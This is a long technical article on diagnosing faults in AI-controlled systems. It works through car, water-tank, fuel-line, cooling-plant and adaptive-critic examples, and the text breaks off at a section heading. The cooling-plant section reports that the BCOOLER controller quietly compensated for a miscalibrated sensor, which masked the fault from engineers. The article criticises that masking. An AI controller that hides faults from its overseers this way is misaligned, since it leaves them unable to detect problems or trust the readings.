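# Fault diagnosis in AI-controlled systems: telling controller faults from plant faults

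## The control loop and the places where a fault can lie

Fault diagnosis is the part of control engineering that deals with noticing early when a machine or process has stopped behaving as it should, and tracing the problem to the part responsible. Engineers developed most of its methods for controllers written as equations or rules. Many vehicles, robots and industrial processes now run under a learned controller, also called a policy. This is a program, usually a neural network, that learned from data how to map observations to actions. When such a system behaves oddly, the fault may lie in the network, the machinery it controls, or the instruments and motors that connect the two. The system can also fail even when each part works correctly.

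### The loop

The plant is the system being controlled, excluding its controller. It could be the body, engine and wheels of a car, a distillation column, or, for an AI agent that works on a computer, the files and programs it acts on. Sensors measure the plant's state. The controller computes a command from those measurements and a goal, such as a speed to hold. Actuators (valves, motors, brakes) turn the command into a physical effect, the plant changes, and the sensors measure again. In a car, this loop repeats many times a second. The supervisor is the human responsible for the system, who sets the goal and can take over. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) similarly describes a typical autonomous machine as sensors, decision and control logic, communications and actuators within an operating environment.

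Because the parts form a loop, a fault's effects seldom stay where it began. Suppose a brake pad drags slightly. The car loses a little speed, the controller adds throttle, and the speedometer returns to the set value. The fault is in the plant, but the first visible sign is an unusually large command from a healthy controller. Or suppose the speed sensor reads 10 per cent too low. The controller then drives the car about 11 per cent too fast, while every number on the dashboard looks right.

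### Detection, isolation, recovery

The vocabulary is fairly settled. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of the system from its acceptable or usual condition, and a failure as a permanent loss of the ability to perform a required function. For example, wear in a bearing is a fault that can lead to a failure if the bearing seizes for good.

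Detection means establishing that something is wrong, and isolation means finding which component is at fault. An engine warning lamp only detects. *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems* (Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues, 2025) adds estimation, which measures how large the fault is and how it develops, and then mitigation, or recovery, which limits the damage or restores the function. *A Guide to Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, by the process-industry consultants Greg Stanley and Associates, divides recovery into what operators do while they wait for a repair, the repair itself, and the return to normal running. The guide also recommends stopping the diagnosis once it has narrowed the cause enough for somebody to take corrective action.

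Most diagnosis is passive, meaning that engineers compare measurements with what a healthy system would produce. In active diagnosis, they also apply test inputs and observe the response. Sheikhi and colleagues consider the active approach promising and underexplored, and think it is most useful when a fault and an ordinary disturbance affect the measurements in nearly the same way.

### One anomaly, eight origins

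Suppose a car driven by a learned controller slows sharply on a motorway with nothing ahead of it. The passenger may feel much the same thing in each of the cases below.

The controller's software or hardware may be corrupt. For example, a memory error can flip one bit in the network's stored weights, so the chip computes a different function from the one training produced. An update that loads the wrong file has the same effect.

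The network may instead run exactly as trained and still give the wrong output in this state. The vehicle standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that brakes because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead, even though no part is broken. The National Academies list several causes of such errors in perception networks, including gaps in the training data, a tendency to do worse on uncommon cases, and human errors in labelling the images. A network can also learn a spurious correlation, as did a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background.

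A wrong training objective looks similar from outside. Suppose the developers penalised every close approach to another vehicle but did not penalise needless braking. Braking at every ambiguous shadow then earns the best score, so the network has learned what the developers rewarded. More training under the same objective would only entrench the habit, whereas more examples of road signs would help in the previous case.

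A fault can also lie in the connections between controller and plant. In these interface faults, the controller's data no longer match the plant's real condition. For example, a stone knocks the radar out of alignment, the beam picks up an overhead bridge, and the radar reports an obstacle in the lane. Braking is the right response to that report, but the report is false. In the process industries, according to Greg Stanley and Associates, sensors are among the equipment that fails most often, and distinguishing sensor problems from process problems is a major issue. On the actuator side, the controller may command light braking while a sticking electronic valve delivers full pressure.

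A component of the plant may fail with no command involved, as when a wheel bearing seizes and drags. The cause may also lie outside the car, as when it runs into deep standing water, slows down, and comes out undamaged. IFAC's glossary calls this a disturbance, an unknown and uncontrolled input. The line between disturbance and fault is less firm than that definition suggests. Sheikhi and colleagues include external disturbances among the possible sources of a fault in their definition, but their mathematics gives natural disturbances a separate symbol and requires a good detector to ignore them.

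The last possibility is a mismatch, in which no single part has failed but the plant or its surroundings have left the range in which the controller was trained. For example, if the owner hitches a heavy trailer to the car, the throttle opening that kept the empty car at speed is far too small on a climb, and the car slows. The National Academies call this distribution shift and trace it to three causes: training data that covered only part of the intended conditions, training in a simulator that differs from reality, and a change in the mix of situations that makes once-rare cases common. They show a robot whose success at grasping objects drops drastically when the scene or the shape of its gripper changes.

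Mismatch can be hard to distinguish from the road-sign case, because almost any network error can be called a gap in training if engineers define the trained range narrowly enough. A workable test is whether they can identify a condition, such as the load or the weather, that differed from training throughout the episode. The trailer case had such a condition, but the road-sign case did not. A system can also have faults from more than one of the eight origins at once. Large plants usually have several unresolved problems at a time, and Greg Stanley and Associates judge that methods that assume a single fault would be nearly useless there without workarounds.

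### Why a learned controller makes the question harder

Classical theory mostly leaves the controller out, which is part of the difficulty. Sheikhi and colleagues set up the problem with five signals. The command *u* that goes into the system and the measurement *y* that comes out are known, while the fault *f*, the disturbance *d* and the noise *w* are unknown. A diagnosis filter uses *u* and *y* to compute a residual, a number that should stay near zero for any command as long as *f* is zero. If a network brakes hard because of a road sign, the residual stays near zero because the car slowed as a healthy car should under full braking. The filter checks how the plant responded to the command, so checking whether the command made sense requires a separate test.

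For a hand-written controller, that test is easy to start, because the control law is also the specification, and anyone with the log can check each output against it by hand. Suppose the rule is to apply 2 per cent of full braking for every metre by which the gap to the car ahead falls short of 50 metres. At a measured gap of 40 metres, the command should be 20 per cent. If the log shows 60 per cent, the controller is not executing its rule. If the log shows 20 per cent, the controller is executing the rule, and the next things to check are the sensor, the plant and whether the rule is a good one.

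An engineer can also recompute a network's output from its stored weights and the logged inputs. If the result differs from the logged output, the weights are corrupted or the hardware is failing. Agreement shows only that the network ran as trained. The trained response may still be wrong, such as 60 per cent braking for a road sign, and nothing in the network's several million weights marks it as an error.

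Goodloe's paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, states the contrast formally. A conventional program *S* comes with a condition ψ on its starting state and a requirement φ on its result. If *S* runs from a state where ψ is true, it must end in a state where φ is true. Engineers can also deduce undesired behaviour from a precise φ, but for a trained network they often have only the examples. Goodloe asks what, beyond many gigabytes of pictures, would specify a hummingbird. The National Academies likewise treat the data as the specification of what a learned component should do. Because nobody can collect every camera image in combination with every lidar scan, they write, "this specification will always be incomplete". Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, that an input between two training cases should get a response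 between theirs.

The contrast has limits. A hand-written law can be bad even when it is executed faithfully, and Greg Stanley and Associates list poor controller tuning among ordinary root causes. Some learned controllers do have an external standard. Goodloe's example is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Engineers know how to build such systems by conventional means, so they can state what a correct output is and test a network against it. An autopilot with a learned component can also have a geofence, a boundary it must not cross, and a monitor can check this in flight. The car could have a similar rule, never to brake hard on an empty road, but applying it requires knowing independently that the road was empty, which again raises the question of whether the sensors were right.

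A mismatch between current conditions and the trained range can also be hard to detect. A detector can be built to raise an alarm when conditions leave that range, but the National Academies point out that such a detector often relies on learned perception and shares its errors. Networks also tend to represent only the features their training task required. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones in a way that never varied in the training data, the network may represent it internally the same way as a familiar object, and the detector then raises no alarm.

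All this makes good records more valuable. Goodloe recommends the equivalent of a flight recorder for learned systems, with enough detail for engineers to work out after an accident why the system responded to its inputs as it did. He adds that such a recorder does little to show beforehand that a system is safe.

### Malfunction and insufficient function

Car makers have two main standards that address this problem. The older one, ISO 26262, covers functional safety. Its vocabulary volume, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), limits the scope to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour of electrical and electronic systems, where malfunction means a departure from the intended function. (IFAC uses the word more narrowly, for an intermittent irregularity.) The other standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise although the system is free of such faults. Its term for the cause is functional insufficiency,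 which is either an insufficient specification or a limit on technical performance. An insufficiency does harm only when a triggering condition activates it. In the road-sign example, the insufficiency is the classifier's low accuracy, and the trigger is whatever circumstance on that stretch of motorway led to the misidentification. ISO notes that these factors are particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning.

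Corrupted weights and the sticking electronic valve fall under ISO 26262. The road sign and the trailer fall under ISO 21448. The wrong training objective can naturally be read as an insufficient specification, which would also put it under ISO 21448. Sensor problems can fall under either standard: a radar with a dead amplifier has malfunctioned (ISO 26262), while one that works as designed but has too short a range has a performance insufficiency (ISO 21448). The seized bearing is mechanical and fits neither standard well.

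A network that mistakes signs for cars has been defective since it left the factory, and ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults. It keeps the two apart for a practical reason. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and looks for deviations from it, so its methods do not cover a function that is unsafe as intended. An investigator who looks only for malfunctions will inspect the braking system, find every component within tolerance, and return the car to service with the defect still in the network.

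The newer ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), applies the same division to AI. It recommends that developers adapt ISO 26262 to handle an AI system's malfunctions and extend ISO 21448 to handle its functional insufficiencies. This arrangement is still provisional, and ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026.

### What the wrong answer costs

Each origin calls for a different action.

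| Origin | Kind of fault | What puts it right |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted weights or hardware | Controller fault: does not compute what it was trained to compute | Reload the software or replace the chip |
| Road sign taken for a car | Controller fault: computes as trained, wrong for the situation | Retrain with such cases; restrict use until then |
| Needless braking costs nothing in training | Controller fault: computes as trained, wrong for the situation | Change the objective, then retrain |
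| Radar out of line | Interface fault | Realign the radar; rely on other sensors until then |
| Sticking brake valve | Interface fault | Repair the valve |
| Seized bearing | Plant fault | Stop and repair the car |
| Standing water | None | Carry on with care |
| Heavy trailer | Mismatch | Unhitch the trailer, or extend the training |

Blaming the wrong component sometimes only wastes money, but it can also do harm. Suppose the engineers blame the network for an error the misaligned radar caused. They add the episode to the training data with the label "do not brake", and the network learns to discount radar reports of an obstacle in the lane. After a mechanic straightens the radar, the network still discounts these reports, even though they are now accurate.

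Taking manual control is usually the cautious choice when the controller's network is faulty, but it may not help with a sticking valve, since the driver's pedal can act through the same valve. Manual control can even make things worse. If a dragging wheel pulls the car to one side and the controller has been steering against the pull, a driver who switches the controller off also removes that correction, at motorway speed and perhaps without knowing it was there. Carrying on is right in standing water but dangerous with a failing bearing, and an emergency stop in a fast lane is risky whatever the cause. When an AI agent makes the diagnosis, a supervisor who disagrees also has to get it to revise its assessment before it acts.

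Whether the fault is in the controller or the plant also determines how many systems need repair. A seized bearing needs fixing only in the car that has it, but a network that wrongly brakes for a certain road sign needs fixing in every car that runs the same weights, including cars that have not yet passed the sign.

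## A worked example: one low tank level, five possible causes

A tank of water with one valve is simple enough to work through every fault by hand. Users draw water off at a steady rate, and the valve lets water in. Each minute the level *h*, in metres, changes by

Δh = 0.10u − 0.05

where *u* is the command to the valve, from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open). A fully open valve adds 10 centimetres a minute, and the users take 5. The level should be 1.0 metre. A small neural network sets the command once a minute, and training has brought it very close to the rule

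u = 0.5 + 2(1.0 − measured h)

When the tank is at its target level, the valve is half open and inflow matches outflow. For each centimetre the level falls below the target, the network opens the valve by another 2 per cent of its range. Substituting this rule into the first equation gives Δh = 0.2(1.0 − h), so the healthy loop closes a fifth of the remaining gap each minute and about nine tenths of the original gap in ten minutes.

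An operator lowers a measuring rod into the tank and finds the level at 0.90 metres. It has been steady for hours, so the loop has settled, but at the wrong value. At least five causes would each produce exactly this level.

The valve may be partly blocked and deliver 0.0714 per unit of command instead of 0.10. It then needs a command of 0.05 / 0.0714 = 0.70 to match the outflow, and the network gives 0.70 only when it reads a level of 0.90. Or the tank may leak 0.02 a minute. The inflow then has to be 0.07, which again requires a command of 0.70 and therefore a level of 0.90.

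The gauge may read 0.1 too high. When the true level is 0.90, the network then receives a reading of 1.0 and commands 0.50, which keeps the level at 0.90.

The remaining two causes are in the network. Training may have left it with an offset of −0.2, so that it computes u = 0.3 + 2(1.0 − h), which reaches the balancing command of 0.50 only at 0.90 metres. Alternatively, training may have gone well and a memory error may have later changed the stored weights, producing the same offset. In the previous section's terms, the blocked valve and the high gauge are interface faults, the leak is a plant fault, and the last two are controller faults.

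### The table of signatures

The operator has the log of measured levels and commands, and can add four checks.

| Cause | Measured level | Command | Plant residual (m per minute) | Second gauge reads | Command minus reference law | Command minus replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (healthy) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked valve | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Leak | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
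| Gauge 0.1 high | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Network trained with offset | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Corrupted weights | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The plant residual is the measured change in level minus the change the tank equation predicts from the logged command. With the blocked valve, the equation predicts a rise of 0.10 × 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.02 a minute, but the level does not move, so the residual is −0.02. Sheikhi and colleagues call this analytical redundancy, because an equation takes the place of a spare instrument. The second gauge provides hardware redundancy.

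The reference law is the rule the network should have learned. The operator applies it to the logged level, but most learned controllers have no such rule to check against. The replay feeds the logged level to a copy of the network archived right after training. The copy's output matches that of the badly trained network, including the offset, but not that of the corrupted network.

The pattern of values across a row is the fault's signature. The blocked valve and the leak have the same signature, while the other three causes each have their own.

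The two right-hand columns also depend on what the log contains. Suppose the gauge is sound and the log stores its reading of 0.90, but a wiring fault adds 0.1 on the way to the network. The network receives 1.0 and correctly commands 0.50. Applying the reference law or the archived network to the logged 0.90 gives 0.70, a difference of −0.20 in both columns, which is the signature of corrupted weights. The remedy is to log both the value the gauge sent and the value the network received.

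Real gauges are noisy too. If readings scatter by a centimetre, the difference between two successive readings scatters by about 1.4 centimetres, and a residual of 2 centimetres a minute is hard to see. Over ten minutes the missing rise adds up to 20 centimetres against the same scatter, so waiting makes the fault easier to detect but delays the alarm. Similarly, raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faults.

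### Separating the valve from the leak

A flow meter on the inlet pipe shows whether the valve is blocked. At a command of 0.70, a working valve passes 0.07 a minute, and the blocked one passes 0.05.

Without a meter, the operator can take the network out of the loop and hold the command at 0.5. The blocked valve then lets in 0.0357 a minute against an outflow of 0.05, so the level falls by 0.0143 a minute. With the leak, it falls by 0.02 a minute. After ten minutes the level is 0.757 metres with the blocked valve and 0.70 with the leak, a difference that even a crude gauge can show. With any of the other three causes, the level does not change.

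The choice of 0.5 matters because the leak and the blocked valve produce equal residuals at u = 0.70, where the feedback has settled the loop. The leak's residual is −0.02 at any valve position, while the blocked valve's is −0.0286u, because a blockage removes a fixed share of the commanded flow. If an operator freezes the valve at 0.70, the level stays steady under either fault, so the operator can't tell which one is present.

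Other valve commands separate the two faults faster than holding at 0.5. With the valve shut, the level falls by 5 or 7 centimetres a minute, depending on the fault. With the valve fully open, it rises by 2.1 or 3.0 centimetres a minute. Full opening separates the faults about one and a half times as fast as holding at 0.5, and it refills the tank during the test.

Operators in the process industries do this routinely and call it switching the loop to manual. In manual, a person sets the valve directly and the controller's output has no effect. Operators often do this when a loop oscillates. If the swings die out in manual, the loop was producing them, through poor controller tuning or a sticking valve. If they continue, they come from somewhere else in the plant. The test reduces control of the level to some extent while it lasts, so the operator needs to know how far the level can safely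 drift.

### How feedback hides a fault

In the tank, the network's rule leaves a visible shortfall of 10 centimetres. Most industrial controllers would remove it because they include integral action. They add up the shortfall over time and open the valve further in proportion to the total. Suppose the controller adds one tenth of the accumulated shortfall to the network's command each minute. The total stops growing only when the shortfall is zero, so the loop can settle only at a measured level of 1.0.

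With integral action, the level now returns to 1.0 metre and stays there despite the blocked valve or the leak. The command still settles at 0.70 and the plant residual is still −0.02, but an operator who watches only the level sees nothing wrong. Integral action also cancels the network's offset. The level is correct and the total command returns to 0.50, so only a comparison of the network's own output with the reference law shows the fault. Integral action does not correct the error caused by the gauge that reads high. The measured level was already 1.0 metre, so there is no shortfall to accumulate, and the true level stays at 0.90.

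The hidden fault uses up the valve's spare capacity. As a leak slowly grows to 0.05 a minute, the controller raises the valve command to 1.0, and the level stays at 1.0 metre. At 0.06 the valve cannot open any further, and the level starts to fall by a centimetre a minute. An alarm on the command could have sounded weeks before the falling level set off an alarm.

The tank's network cannot do this on its own because it responds only to the current level. A network with memory can, and so can one that engineers regularly retrain on fresh plant data.

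### Designing a test input

A few sums were enough to find a good test command for the tank. For larger systems, Matei, Zhenirovsky and colleagues (2022), in *A control approach to fault disambiguation*, used an optimiser to find test commands. They list three reasons why a diagnosis stays ambiguous, all of which apply to the tank: too few sensors, a system in steady state, and fast controllers that obscure the fault's effects.

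The example is a simulated fuel line. A pump feeds an engine from a tank, and a feedback controller holds the flow at a set value. Leaks can open at four points along the pipe. For each leak, the diagnosis program finds the size that best reproduces the measurements, then computes how probable that explanation is. When the program had only the flow measurement at the engine, it gave all four leaks a probability of 0.25, because each could explain the data equally well at nearly the same size.

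The optimiser then searched for a sequence of pump speeds, with 20 changes over 500 seconds, that would make the predicted flows for the four leaks differ as much as possible. It tested candidates on a neural network that imitated the physical model, and the search took about 25 seconds. Under the new input, with little measurement noise, the true leak was the most probable in all four cases, with a probability between 0.44 and 0.51. With more noise, its probability was between 0.35 and 0.37.

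These numbers do not support the abstract's claim that the method eliminates the uncertainty. When the first leak was the true one, the second still had a probability of 0.33. Matei and colleagues measured uncertainty as Shannon entropy, which in that case fell from 2 bits to about 1.6. With the ordinary controller running, also reading the fuel level in the tank had already reduced it to about 0.1 bit, and the true leak had a probability of at least 0.95 in every case. In this system, adding one gauge reduced the uncertainty far more than the best input they found.

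The test also replaces the controller for more than eight minutes, during which the engine does not get the flow it requires. Matei and colleagues suggest instead adding to the normal command a small test signal designed to disturb the system's stability as little as possible, but they did not try it.

### When no calculation can separate two faults

Sheikhi and colleagues state that, in general, a fault can be isolated if no combination of disturbances and other faults would produce the same measurements. So if each fault can vary arbitrarily over time, telling the faults apart requires at least as many measured outputs as faults. The tank has only one measured output, its level, and at least two faults affect it.

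Adding the inlet flow meter gives the system two outputs, so each fault has a pair of residuals, one for the level and one for the flow. The blocked valve gives (−0.02, −0.02), the leak gives (−0.02, 0), and a faulty meter that reads 0.02 low gives (0, −0.02). Each fault is easy to recognise alone, but the residuals for a leak and a low-reading meter add up to the same pair as the blocked valve. The operator can rule out that combination only by assuming that two faults have not occurred at once, and this assumption often fails in large plants.

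A fourth possibility is that nothing has failed and the users are drawing 0.07 a minute instead of 0.05. Every number, including the inlet flow, would then be the same as in the leak case, and only a meter on the outlet pipe would show the difference.

Knowing how a fault behaves over time can sometimes replace a sensor. A leak is an additive fault because it subtracts a fixed amount, and a blocked valve is a multiplicative fault because it multiplies the command. If both stay constant for a while, the residual equals some number times *u* plus another number, and a line fitted through the logged residuals and commands gives both numbers. The fit works only if the command has varied, because at rest *u* stays at 0.70 and all the points coincide. Sheikhi and colleagues describe a road test of this approach on a Renault Grand Scenic with a weakened steering actuator and a constant error in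 the steering command. The filter used in the test estimated both faults within 0.15 seconds.

The plant residual detects the high gauge's offset only when it first appears, because the residual depends on changes in level and a constant offset does not change. The measured level jumps by 0.1 metres in one minute and the residual jumps with it, but a minute later the residual is back at zero. If the gauge instead drifts by 0.1 metres over a year, there is no jump. Sheikhi and colleagues treat this as a general property of such systems, in which a constant error remains in the fault estimate however long the filter runs. The second gauge or the operator's rod can therefore reveal an offset here that no analysis of the first gauge's log can.

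Tampering raises the same problem in a form where the motive matters. Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, consider a plant in which something unknown is pushing on the state, and ask whether it is a physical fault or an attacker who has altered the commands. Their filter estimates the push, η. An altered command can push the state only in directions in which the actuators act, given by a matrix B, while a fault pushes in other directions, given by a matrix E. Their metric is

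M(η) = (distance of η from the directions in B) − (distance of η from the directions in E)

A positive value of the metric means a fault, and a negative value means an attack. At zero, the two are indistinguishable. The simulated plant has two state variables, which a command moves in the ratio 3 to 2 and a fault moves in the ratio 2 to 5. The metric correctly classified one fault and one attack, although it was not yet positive for the fault during the first 0.2 seconds, while the filter was still converging.

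The method assumes that sensors measure every state variable correctly and that faults and attacks never coincide. It can't separate the causes in the tank example because the tank has only one state variable. A push can only raise or lower the level, so both distances are always zero, and so is M. The metric also separates causes by where they enter the system, which doesn't quite match the distinction between controller faults and plant faults. A worn valve acts through the same channel as an altered command, so the metric would class it as an attack.

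Roy and Dey also give a formula for the altered command that imitates a given fault. The imitation is perfect only if the fault lies in a direction the actuators can reach. The fault in their example does not, so the imitation is imperfect, but the metric would still be negative for it.

### Model error and disturbance in predictive control

Many plants use model predictive control, in which the controller uses a model of the plant to predict the effects of candidate commands and applies the best one. Its prediction error is the same as the plant residual. Controllers commonly correct for this error by treating its latest value as a constant disturbance and adding it to the next predictions. This returns the level to its target, much as integral action does, but the disturbance estimate combines the effects of a wrong model with those of a real change in demand.

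If the model's figure for the valve is wrong, the prediction error grows in magnitude with the command, from −0.0143 at 0.5 to −0.02 at 0.7. If the users are drawing more water, the error is the same at every command. An engineer could tell these two causes apart by plotting the error against the command and looking for a slope.

The plot can mislead when the controller is running. Suppose the valve is sound and demand varies over the day. When demand rises, the prediction error becomes more negative, the level drops, and the controller opens the valve. The log then shows larger errors at larger commands, much as it would with a blocked valve, but here the higher demand caused both. Small deliberate changes to the command, made without regard to the level, break this link. These are test inputs again, but now the controller keeps running during the test.

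### Residuals for larger plants

The table for the tank needed one equation, but a water network or a chemical plant needs dozens, and a fault in one part disturbs the readings in others. Steude, Diedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information*, replace the equations with a neural network trained on normal operation, which produces residuals for each subsystem. A second program uses the list of subsystems with large residuals and a graph of which subsystems can affect which to look for the most likely origin. It favours subsystems that can affect the ones with symptoms, are close to them in the graph, show symptoms themselves, and come first in a chain of subsystems with symptoms.

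In simulations, the list of suspects included the true cause in 82 per cent of cases, and the method narrowed the search in 73 per cent. The graph needs no equations, and engineers can often take it from existing documents. But it helps little in a feedback loop. In the tank, the valve affects the level, the level affects the gauge, the gauge affects the network, and the network affects the valve, so every part can affect every other.

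In *PIA* (November 2026), Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour keep the equations and have a language model write them. The model receives a plain-language description of the plant that covers what each signal means, how pumps, tanks and valves connect, and when the controllers switch. It then proposes residuals, such as a tank's change in level minus its net inflow, and tests each one on records of normal operation. The test software fits the unknown constants, then reports how often the residual raises a false alarm on records it was not fitted to and whether it reacts when a signal is artificially shifted. The model revises its set and submits between 4 and 24 residuals. It is not used after that, and the finished detector consists of about twenty short formulas that an engineer can read.

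They tested this on BATADAL, a public benchmark of attacks on a water network with 43 signals. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attack hours that raise an alarm, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Detectors written by Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.878, against 0.504 for the best of six statistical and neural detectors. Most of the gain came from attacks in which false readings hid the intruder's actions. In one, the replayed pressure at a pumping station looked normal by itself but no longer agreed with the live pressure at the neighboring station. In every session, the residual that flagged each detected attack involved the component under attack.

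The tests against data mattered more than the documentation. Without access to the records, the model's F1 fell by 0.28. With the records but only a one-sentence description and anonymous signal names, its F1 was 0.858. This also makes it less likely that the model had just memorised the benchmark, which has been public since 2018. The full description mainly helped with isolation, raising the share of test attacks traced to the right component from 71 to 100 per cent.

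Every detector missed one attack for most of its duration. The attack altered a tank's level reading on its way to a controller while the reported level stayed within its normal band, and the Opus detectors had an alarm on for only 19 per cent of the time. This corresponds to the wiring fault in the tank example, where the controller receives a different level from the one logged. Within the normal band, the switching rules may allow the pumps to be either on or off, in which case the logged level is consistent with whatever the pumps do. All the test cases were attacks, so the results for blocked valves and leaks could differ.

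### A cooling plant under learned control

The cooling plants of large buildings are among the few industrial systems run by a learned controller for which there is a published account of what went wrong. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments by DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane at a university and a mixed-use commercial building. Their system, BCOOLER, used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the measured results of its actions. Every five minutes it set target temperatures and flows for the chillers, which cool the building's water, and chose how many machines to run. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and 24 safety and comfort readings for up to 100,000 candidate actions, and BCOOLER discarded those likely to break a limit. Over three months at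 each site, it used 9 per cent less energy than Trane's rule-based controller at one site and 13 per cent less at the other.

The engineers found sensor faults from the start: missing data, physically impossible values, sudden jumps, sensors stuck at one reading, and sensors whose units differed from those of their limits. They recalculated what they could and dropped the rest from the training data. In operation, automatic checks caught many of the same problems, and the system filled short gaps with recent values. Some faults were found only because somebody was watching BCOOLER's performance closely, or because the plant had rejected its control.

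They checked for slow drift by comparing two sensors, as with the second gauge. When only one chiller is running, the water leaving it is the same water that enters the common supply pipe, so the sensors at those two points should nearly agree. A plot of one against the other showed that their readings differed, and then a jump when someone recalibrated the chiller's sensor.

BCOOLER also learned to work around such an error. The supply water was to be no warmer than 45 °F, but at one point a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the one on the supply pipe. Setting the chiller to 45 therefore produced water that measured 43 in the pipe, colder than necessary. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47 and got 45. Luo and colleagues list this among its improvements, and it did save energy. But it also masked the fault, as integral action does, because the readings that matter looked right and only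 the odd setting showed the fault. The workaround is sound only if the pipe's sensor is accurate. If that sensor was reading 2 °F low, the building was getting water above the limit while every check passed. And after a technician corrects the chiller's sensor, a setting of 47 would produce water at 47 until BCOOLER's networks, which were retrained daily, had adapted.

The equipment changed too. Scale and dirt build up in a chiller's heat exchanger over months or years and reduce its efficiency, which jumps back up after cleaning. Daily retraining let BCOOLER adjust to these changes, but nothing in the account shows it reporting them as faults.

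The engineers found a controller fault by changing one action in a recorded situation, for instance moving a chiller's target temperature by half a degree, and comparing the networks' predicted change in energy with what cooling experts and past data led them to expect. Early versions predicted no change. The rule-based controller had nearly always taken the same actions, so a network could ignore the actions and still predict its records with a low average error. Only these tests exposed the defect. A few dozen of these expected effects became the main criterion for releasing a new version. They served as a partial reference law, because nobody could write the controller's full law.

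Other faults lay in the limits set on BCOOLER, not in the plant or the networks. Sometimes BCOOLER produced no action, and the engineers traced this to contradictory limits. They also regularly compared its decisions with those of the older rule-based controller, and found that the limits kept BCOOLER from useful actions that the older controller was taking. When no action was possible, or when a reading broke its limit by too much, control returned automatically to the rule-based controller, and an operator had to flip a switch before BCOOLER could resume. This handover protects the building, but it doesn't identify the fault, because a bad sensor, a bad limit and a bad prediction all trigger it.

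Few learned controllers have run in real buildings since BCOOLER. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts BCOOLER as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11 per cent of the studies had reached a real building. It also describes a controller, trained on a simplified model, that held indoor temperatures in a real building better than the best rule-based controller through a two-month cooling season. Most work on sensor faults has aimed to tolerate them. For example, in *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2021) use networks to propose several estimates of the room temperature, then pass the most credible one to the controller.

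The most detailed recent system, described in *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026), uses learned valve control for hotel cooling. So far it runs on 104 units in shadow mode, logging its advice while the existing controller operates the valves. The first version learned from a simulator built from the building's records. On some units, the simulator had wrongly learned to associate open valves with hot rooms, when in fact the old controller had opened the valves because the rooms were hot. The misleading plot from predictive control in a real building shows the same error, which was one reason the team abandoned the simulator.

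Their forecasting network keeps learning on site. Filters reject missing or impossible readings and limit how far any single reading can shift the network. A sensor that reads a steady 2 degrees high would pass the filters, and because the limit applies to each five-minute cycle separately, the network would gradually learn the error. A separate model outside the loop estimates how much energy the building would have used under its old controller. It takes no input from the forecaster or the valve controller, so their errors cannot distort the estimate.

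Once the learned controller is active, energy use above that estimate could mean a bad policy or a fouled heat exchanger, and the total alone would not show which. Alternating the two controllers day by day, as Luo and colleagues did for their energy comparison, would help distinguish the two causes. A fouled heat exchanger would raise consumption every day, while a bad policy would raise it only on the days the learned controller ran.

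## A neural controller that learns while it operates

BCOOLER retrained its networks once a day. Some controllers update theirs at every control step while the plant is running, so that they can adapt to unforeseen damage. The learning itself can go wrong, which gives the controller another way to fail. But a program can also measure how fast the networks are changing and use that as evidence when diagnosing a fault.

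Pedro de Lima and Gary Yen at Oklahoma State University designed a monitor that uses this evidence to tell controller faults from plant faults. They published it in Yen (2005), *Adaptive Critic for Controller Malfunction Accommodation*, and De Lima and Yen (2007), *Accommodating controller malfunctions through fault tolerant control architecture*. The full design is in de Lima's doctoral thesis (2005), *A Supervised Fault Tolerant Control Architecture for Nonlinear Systems*.

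### Three networks that train each other

The controller has to make the plant's outputs follow a reference signal, and it consists of three neural networks. The identification network predicts the plant's next output from the command and recent measurements. After a fault its predictions are wrong at first, and training gradually turns it into a model of the damaged plant. The action network chooses the commands. The critic network estimates the cost of carrying on in the present way, which is

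J(t) = U(t) + γU(t+1) + γ²U(t+2) + …

Here U is the cost at one moment. It grows with the tracking error, the gap between output and reference, and can also include the control effort. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later errors count for less. With γ = 0.9, an error ten steps ahead counts about a third as much as the same error now.

The identification network shows how a slightly different command would change the next output, and the critic shows how that change would affect the cost. The training program combines the two to find which way to change each command, then adjusts the action network's weights by a small step to move the command in that direction. A setting called the learning rate scales the step. The program updates all three networks at every iteration of the control loop.

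No proof guarantees that this process will succeed. De Lima reviews the available stability proofs for neural controllers and finds that they require conditions that unknown faults rule out, such as a linear plant, known dynamics, or training that finishes before operation begins. Training can get stuck in a local minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the error even though much better weights exist. It can also diverge, with each step increasing the error and making the next step larger. In both cases the software runs correctly but issues the wrong commands for the situation.

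The monitor keeps a bank of stored networks. For the healthy plant and for each fault the controller has already mastered, the bank holds a copy of all three networks, and these copies no longer learn. When a known condition returns, the monitor loads the matching set into the controller, which goes on learning from there. (De Lima calls the monitor a supervisor.)

### The three indexes

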